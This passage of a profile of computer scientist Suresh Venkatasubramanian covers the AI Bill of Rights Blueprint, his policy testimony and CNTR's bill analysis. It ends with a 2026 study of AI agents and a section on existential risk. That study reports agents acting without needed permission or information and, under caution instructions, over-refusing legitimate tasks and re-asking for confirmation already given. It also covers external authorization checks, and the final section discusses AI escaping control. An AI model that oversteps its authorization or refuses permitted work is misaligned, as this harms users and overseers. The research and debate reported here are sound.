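- Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback: when a person overrules the software, the correction should reach every part of the system and undo the consequences of the original decision.

The last item responds to cases like that of a patient whose hospital's software confused her medication history with her dog's. She found out what had gone wrong, but her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

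Some of these expectations are demanding. Removing one person's influence from a trained model can require retraining it, and the rule about explainable models would keep most modern machine learning out of the courtroom.

### From the fairness papers to the Blueprint

The Blueprint's clearest link to Venkatasubramanian's research is its passage on proxies, meaning data that can stand in for race or another protected trait. Under the Blueprint, developers should test whether other attributes in their data correlate with demographic information, and remove any proxy they find or, at a minimum, make sure it doesn't get undue weight. The 2014 disparate impact paper started from the same idea. The link is an inference, because the Blueprint's endnotes don't cite that paper and the idea was common in the field by 2022.

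The Blueprint's test is also weaker than the paper's. Suppose a data set has two yes-or-no columns. The first is a coin flip. The second matches the first for everyone in one group and is the opposite for everyone in the other. Neither column alone correlates with group membership, but together they reveal it perfectly. Checking the columns one at a time would miss this, but the 2014 method trains a predictor on all the columns together and would catch it with a suitable predictor. The paper also derived its threshold from the four-fifths rule, while the Blueprint sets no threshold. Developers in the United States, where zip code, school and income all correlate with race to some extent, therefore have to decide for themselves how much correlation is too much.

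The Blueprint avoids treating disparate impact as a single number, a mistake for which Venkatasubramanian and Friedler had criticized themselves in their 2019 paper on abstraction. It defines algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" because of a protected trait. The word "unjustified" leaves room for the questions a court would ask after a disparity has been calculated. The Blueprint says developers should use several measures of disparity, document a reason for continuing to use a system that produces a disparity, and reconsider the system if they can't reduce the disparity enough. It also warns against assuming that a tool validated in one place will work in another, which is close to the 2019 paper's portability trap.

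### The objections in 2022

The most common complaint about the Blueprint was that nobody had to obey it. A disclaimer at the front says that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". Hendrix mentioned a *Wired* article that faulted it for leaving out large technology companies, and a *Protocol* headline about its lack of specific recommendations for rules.

Venkatasubramanian accepted the point about legal force but called the Blueprint a start. Writing laws was up to Congress, and he thought the document might never have appeared if OSTP had insisted on a law. Friedler made a similar case at a December 2022 event, recorded in Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). She said that the principles were not new, and that the contribution was to give them White House backing and help put them into practice. Engler was sympathetic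 but thought it was probably a mistake to call a long advisory paper a bill of rights, to which Venkatasubramanian replied that the team "may have had one or two discussions about the title".

On launch day he drew a comparison with prescription drugs, telling Brown that people can trust them because the Food and Drug Administration keeps untested ones off the market. But the agency can do this because the law lets it refuse approval, and nobody had similar power over a hiring algorithm or a bail score.

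The exceptions for police and security agencies are more troubling. The disclaimer says the principles don't limit any lawful government activity, "including law enforcement, national security, or intelligence activities", and that notice may be inappropriate where it would expose police methods. Yet the appendix lists predictive policing, license plate readers and real-time facial recognition among the systems the Blueprint should cover. At the Brookings event, Harlan Yu, who runs the civil rights group Upturn, said he was "extremely troubled" by the disclaimer because these are the areas where people most need protection. But he thought politics had made it unavoidable, and he called the Blueprint a major step forward. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted no exceptions, according to *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*, a Nexus of Privacy blog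 post that collected reactions.

Venkatasubramanian, whose official title included the word "justice", didn't really defend the exceptions. He told Hendrix that law enforcement had well-known concerns and "very little governance". One of his examples was software that tries to separate the DNA of several people in a mixed sample. Police often use such tools during an investigation, before any court would examine the evidence.

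Others thought the Blueprint was too gloomy. Venkatasubramanian recalled that even people inside the government had asked why the team was so negative about technology. He answered that safety belts don't make cars worse and let people drive faster. The Blueprint mentions benefits, such as computers that predict the paths of storms and algorithms that identify diseases, but its case studies are overwhelmingly about harm.

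A stronger version of the complaint concerns cost. A small company that screens job applicants with a simple formula would fall within the Blueprint's scope and would be expected to consult the public, test the formula before use, have it independently evaluated and report regularly. The Blueprint says that measures should be proportionate to the risk, but it doesn't estimate their cost or say which ones a small company could skip. This mattered little while the document was voluntary, but it would matter more if a legislature copied the expectations into law.

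### What governments did with it

Agencies announced related plans on launch day, though the Blueprint didn't prompt all of them. Federal News Network's *White House AI 'Bill of Rights' sets higher bar for agencies* reported that the health department was considering a rule against discrimination by algorithms in health care. The department had proposed that rule in August 2022, two months before the Blueprint, and finalized it in 2024.

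The definition of algorithmic discrimination had a clearer effect. In February 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14091 on racial equity, which used the definition almost word for word, as *Fast Company* noted in a profile of Venkatasubramanian quoted by the Computing Community Consortium. The order added limited English proficiency to the list of protected traits. Unlike the Blueprint, it could also instruct agencies. Mulligan (2023), in *Remarks of Principal Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer Deirdre K. Mulligan*, said it directed them to root out bias in AI and look for ways to involve their civil rights experts in technology decisions. This addressed Yu's complaint at Brookings that only a few of the plans agencies had written under an earlier racial equity order discussed technology at all.

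Executive Order 14110, the broad order on AI that Biden signed in October 2023, went further. It required the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies operate, to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. These were to draw on the Blueprint and on a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and they included consulting the public, reducing discrimination, giving notice and letting people appeal to a human.

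The budget office issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. Agencies had until December 1 of that year to adopt the practices or stop using any AI that did not comply, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. The memo's category of "rights-impacting" AI closely followed the Blueprint's list of rights, opportunities and critical services. The memo also narrowed the gap on policing by treating federal uses such as crime forecasting and facial recognition as rights-impacting by default, although it exempted national security systems. But it applied only to AI, and its definition of AI excluded software that follows only human-written rules, so it probably would not have covered Venkatasubramanian's spreadsheet.

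Within 18 months, much of a voluntary document had become binding on federal agencies, though not on private companies. Most of this rested on two presidential orders, which Donald Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In April his budget office replaced M-24-10 with a new memo, M-25-21. Agencies still had to test "high-impact" AI systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The new memo dropped the separate duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination and to let people opt out. That same month, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law, the doctrine from which Venkatasubramanian's fairness research had begun.

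OSTP changed direction. One of its advisers, Dean Ball, was the organizing author of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Statecraft, an interview series about policymaking. The July 2025 plan emphasized faster development and fewer regulations. It also recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the national risk management framework.

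The Blueprint never had legal force, so nobody needed to repeal it. It is now in the Biden White House's online archive, under a banner that describes the site as historical material "frozen in time".

In 2022 Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that he hoped state legislatures would take up the principles without waiting for Congress. Colorado came close in 2024 with a law on AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected trait. This closely resembles the Blueprint's definition, but is narrower because it replaces "unjustified" with "unlawful". In 2025 the legislature postponed the law before it took effect. That December, Trump signed an order against state AI laws in which he singled out Colorado's, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might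 force AI models to produce false results.

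## What has he done and argued at Brown since 2022?

Brown University hired Venkatasubramanian in 2021 as a professor in its computer science department and its Data Science Initiative. He also took a job in Washington that year and spent his first academic year there, visiting Providence occasionally. He called the arrangement "a whirlwind" in *Five Questions for Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, from Brown's Data Science Institute. He began full-time at Brown in 2022.

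The Initiative has since become the Data Science Institute, and Venkatasubramanian is its deputy director. His department's page also lists him as Dean's Professor of Data Science and Computer Science, Professor of Humanities, and director of CNTR. His fall 2026 course is "So you think you want to govern AI?", and he is due to teach "Fairness in Automated Decision Making" in spring 2027. He also co-founded ARIA, a Brown institute for research on AI assistants, according to Brown CS (2026).

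### From "Computing for the People" to CNTR

When Brown hired him, he and Brown computer scientist Seny Kamara were planning a Center for Computing for the People. He told Brown CS News that the way computer scientists frame a question is never neutral, so they should make their values explicit. He wanted to help "people who are not being represented well by technology".

By October 2022 the planned center had roughly its present name. Leah Rosenbloom, a doctoral student helping to set it up, described its purpose more bluntly to the Brown Daily Herald. She said people were designing much of today's technology to make money or to help state governments control the population, and she saw the center as "a resistance to that".

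CNTR's exact founding date is unclear. Venkatasubramanian was calling himself its director by January 2023, and Polhemus (2024) reports in *Brown CS annual Conduit magazine highlights how CNTR is putting people first* that Brown announced its founding in 2023. Yet the center celebrated its first anniversary in April 2025 (CNTR, 2025).

CNTR's *About* page lists three main goals: to train computer scientists who can anticipate how technology will affect people, to develop design methods that aim at more than speed and scale, and to work with communities on their concerns. The MacArthur and Ford foundations, the Data Science Institute and anonymous donors help fund CNTR.

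Its educational work includes a Tech and Policy Summer School and a handbook on socially responsible computing, launched at the anniversary party. dblp also lists a 2023 paper that Venkatasubramanian co-wrote on putting ethics into programming assignments, subtitled "It's Harder Than it Looks".

### Advice to regulators and Congress

After leaving the White House, he kept advising governments, and in 2022 he joined Data & Society's board. On January 31, 2023, he spoke at a hearing on AI in employment held by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against job discrimination. Nearly 3,000 people attended, according to DCI Consulting's *EEOC Hearing on Employment Discrimination in AI*.

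His written statement, *Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, asked the commission to follow the Blueprint in covering any automated system, whether or not it counts as AI. He wanted the EEOC to direct developers to:

- test the software together with the people who act on its results;
- identify risks, look for unjustified differences between groups, and reduce them as far as possible;
- keep monitoring the system, because retraining on new data can change how it behaves;
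- use only data that research has shown to have a causal influence on the outcome.

He asked the commission only to "strongly encourage" explainable models and human oversight.

The causal requirement is the most demanding. Zip codes might predict which employees stay longest, but a developer would have to show that living in a particular place makes people stay. The rule would also exclude the bookshelf in Narayanan's hiring example. Employers never see how the applicants they rejected would have performed, so good causal evidence is scarce. A strict version of the rule might therefore exclude many ordinary hiring criteria.

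The EEOC also lacked power over the companies that sell hiring tools, as Engler had pointed out. It published guidance on discrimination by hiring software in May 2023 but removed it from its website in January 2025.

On March 8, 2023, he presented a broader version of the argument to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. According to the official hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Senator Ron Johnson said at the start that Republicans would stay away because the chairman had refused to let the psychologist Jordan Peterson testify by video.

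Venkatasubramanian (2023) asked Congress to require independent testing before and after deployment, clear lines of responsibility, plans for reducing harm, explanations of individual decisions, human alternatives where reasonable, and public reporting on all of these. He told the senators that "we don't actually know for sure" whether and how machine learning systems work. He wanted the law to cover private companies as well as government. He also asked Congress to fund research that combines computer science with the social sciences, since advocates, journalists and researchers doing such work had uncovered all the harms he described. In one case, a company's cameras had penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, so some drivers lost bonuses.

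He has continued this work in academic papers and through the Association for Computing Machinery, where he co-chairs a US policy subcommittee on AI and algorithms. In 2024 he co-wrote a paper with Alex Oesterling, Usha Bhalla and Himabindu Lakkaraju on putting the Blueprint into practice. According to its dblp listing, the paper offers recommendations for practitioners, researchers and policy makers.

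Venkatasubramanian returned to privacy in *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis* (Ramanan and Vinod, 2025), which he wrote with four co-authors. They divide the uses of genetic data into clinical practice, research, forensic and government use, and recreation, such as ancestry tests. They find gaps in the rules, particularly on genetic discrimination, and propose a framework for assessing the risks.

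The paper leaves open what consent means when relatives share DNA. Shared DNA is a problem for the usual approach to privacy, including t-closeness, which treats each row of a table as one person's information. A woman who uploads her genome also reveals much about her brother, who may never have agreed to it and has no row to remove. The paper also leaves open how to handle data that crosses borders and what happens if genetic data ends up in large language models.

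### Reading 1,804 bills

By 2025, US legislators were introducing AI bills faster than most people could read them. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026), Pham, Radiya-Dixit, Venkatasubramanian and two colleagues from CNTR and the American Civil Liberties Union analyzed 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They mostly used older and simpler tools than chatbots because they thought the tool should suit the job.

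They first sorted the bills by subject. They used a form of latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups words that tend to occur together into topics and describes each bill as a mixture of those topics. This produced 12 topics, which the researchers combined by hand into seven groups. A bill could belong to more than one group. The largest groups were synthetic content and generative AI, with 542 bills, and task forces, with 531. The consumer protection group, which covers requirements such as audits, impact assessments and notice, had only 319. Legislators were therefore more likely to propose studying AI than to propose these safeguards, which were close to what he had asked Congress for in 2023.

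The next step was to look for copied text. Lobbyists and advocates often write model bills for legislators to adapt. The researchers split each bill into sentences, and scored pairs of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more. They tried this with three models:

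- one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law;
- one that Workday, a human resources software company, had reportedly promoted;
- one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group.

The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 followed the Lawyers' Committee's text almost section by section, but left out its part on data security. Bills resembling Workday's text peaked at five in 2024, and only one appeared in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have contributed to the fall. This is plausible, but the numbers are very small, with only about 25 matches across all three models.

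A match also doesn't show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, but four bills from that year match it, so some of the shared wording may come from an earlier source. And texts can score high despite an important difference, such as the single word that made Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination narrower than the Blueprint's.

In its most original part, the report treats each defined term in a bill as a point and draws an arrow from one term to another if the first term's definition uses the second. A program can then look for loops. In the AI Civil Rights Act, the definition of "process" mentions personal data, the definition of "personal data" excludes de-identified data, and the definition of "de-identified data" relies on "process". Deleting a few words would break this loop.

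Some circular legal definitions cause harm. The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a "consumer report" as one that comes from a "consumer reporting agency", and defines the agency as a business that supplies consumer reports. Data brokers have used this circularity to argue that some of the law's requirements don't apply to them.

Counting arrows also shows which terms matter most. In a 2024 federal privacy bill with 60 defined terms, 36 definitions used "individual", so changing the definition of that word would affect more than half of the others. But the program only detects that one definition mentions another. A lawyer still has to decide whether one really depends on the other, and whether circular definitions create a loophole.

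CNTR's related project, AISLE, opened a public library of AI bills in March 2026, according to Brown University (2026). Its team also evaluates some of the bills in more detail. An earlier version scored the similarity of two bills by dividing the number of listed provisions they shared by the number that appeared in either. If one bill has 10 of the provisions, another has 12, and they share 8, the score is 8 out of 14, or 57%. This method can identify bills that do the same thing in different words, which a comparison of sentences would miss. CNTR (2025) acknowledged that its first selection of bills was unrepresentative and left out facial recognition and surveillance.

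### When an AI agent should stop

In 2026 Venkatasubramanian and his doctoral student Victor Ojewale won the best paper award at RLEval, a workshop on evaluating AI agents. Agents are AI models that can use tools, for example to edit records or send payments. They argued in the winning paper that most tests check whether an agent completed a task, not whether it should have. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) develops the same argument and reports an experiment.

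They call the problem "compliance bias", meaning that agents have an incentive to go ahead without the information or permission they need. In one popular benchmark, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. On some web tasks, an agent that stops gets the same score of zero as one that leaks a customer's credit card number.

Their remedy is to put checks outside the model, in the software that carries out its actions. Suppose a manager tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus". The first check looks for required information, such as which Sarah and how much. The second confirms the current state of the system, for instance that an earlier step worked. The third uses a separate AI model to judge whether the user has authorized this particular action. If a check fails, the software blocks the action, and the agent asks for what is missing,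 verifies the facts or passes the case to a person.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this on 144 simulated tasks in human resources and computer operations. The right response was to stop in 120 of them, while in the other 24 the user had supplied everything needed. They compared agents with no special instructions, agents told to be careful, and agents with the external checks. Each cell below gives the percentage of hazardous actions blocked, followed by the percentage of legitimate tasks completed.

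| Model | No policy | Instructions only | External checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68 / 71 | 78 / 79 | 90 / 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 / 25 | 76 / 4 | 91 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74 / 54 | 78 / 67 | 88 / 83 |

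In the most striking case, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 legitimate tasks after being instructed to be careful. Some models kept prompting for confirmation that the user had already given.

The external checks blocked more hazardous actions for every model, but the paper overstates how much they helped with legitimate tasks. It says the checks made all seven models dramatically more useful than instructions alone, yet Llama completed 18 legitimate tasks with the checks and 20 with instructions, and GPT-5.4-mini completed only one more with the checks. "Compliance bias" is also an odd name for the Claude models' behavior, since they mostly refused too much.

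Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also recommend showing the authorizing model only the user's message, to make it harder to manipulate, but in the experiment it was given the whole conversation. They call the evidence preliminary and note that a company with hundreds of different tools would need people with the authority to write a policy for each one. Still, the results are a good argument for measuring both kinds of error, because the cautious GPT-4o would have looked like a success if the test had counted only blocked actions.

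### Existential risk

Venkatasubramanian has said little publicly about existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control away from people. In his 2023 Senate testimony he said that AI systems are not magic, and are not "about to bring about the downfall of humanity". He compared them to drugs, cars and planes, which also need guardrails. He described a bad future in which people with money and power control a world shaped by algorithms and leave everyone else behind.

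He expressed similar views in July 2025. "It's not alive. It's not conscious. It's us," he said in Brown University's *Brown computer scientist on generative AI's opportunities, threats* (2025), where he also likened AI to a calculator. The accompanying article says he considers many fears about AI "overblown", which is the university's word, and mentions the fear that AI will take over the planet. He also said that AI might replace people whose work required only "B-minus / C-plus answers". He was describing the systems of the time, and newer ones do better than that. His 2026 work on agents comes closer to questions of control but doesn't discuss extinction.

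Others in the field are much more worried, though they weren't replying to him. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) in August that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to discuss it. The same article cites an estimate of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

A researcher who contributed to an expert survey by Imagining the Digital Future, a center at Elon University, goes further and expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years unless people change course. The researcher thinks human extinction could be more likely than not, and that it might come quickly, through a rogue AI, or slowly, as people lose their influence over society. Preventing extinction should therefore be "an overriding priority", the researcher concludes, since no other effort will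 matter if humanity is gone.

Part of this disagreement is over evidence about how fast AI will improve and whether people will be able to control it. The reasons Venkatasubramanian has given on these questions are weak. A system doesn't have to be alive or conscious to delete the wrong database, and a calculator doesn't take actions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian themselves stress that AI agents do take actions, that the results can be irreversible, and that one unchecked assumption can lead to a series of mistakes. "It's us" is a better reply to stories about machines with a will of their own, but it doesn't address the possibility that people will slowly give up control by their own choices. On the other side, the five-year forecast and Hinton's odds are judgments rather than measurements, and Ibrahim said that any figure more precise than "not zero" would be a guess.

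The rest is about priorities, which better forecasts wouldn't settle. Two senators could agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and still disagree about whether to spend the next hearing on that risk or on software that is wrongly cutting off people's benefits. Venkatasubramanian testified almost entirely about harms of the second kind, which had already happened to identifiable people.

The two agendas overlap, since independent testing and clear responsibility would help with both. But his proposals to Congress concentrate on systems that companies or agencies deploy on the public, while a model capable of escaping human control might do so in a laboratory before its release. The external checks he and Ojewale designed could also be used in laboratories, but their experiment did not test whether the checks would work against an agent that was trying to get around them.
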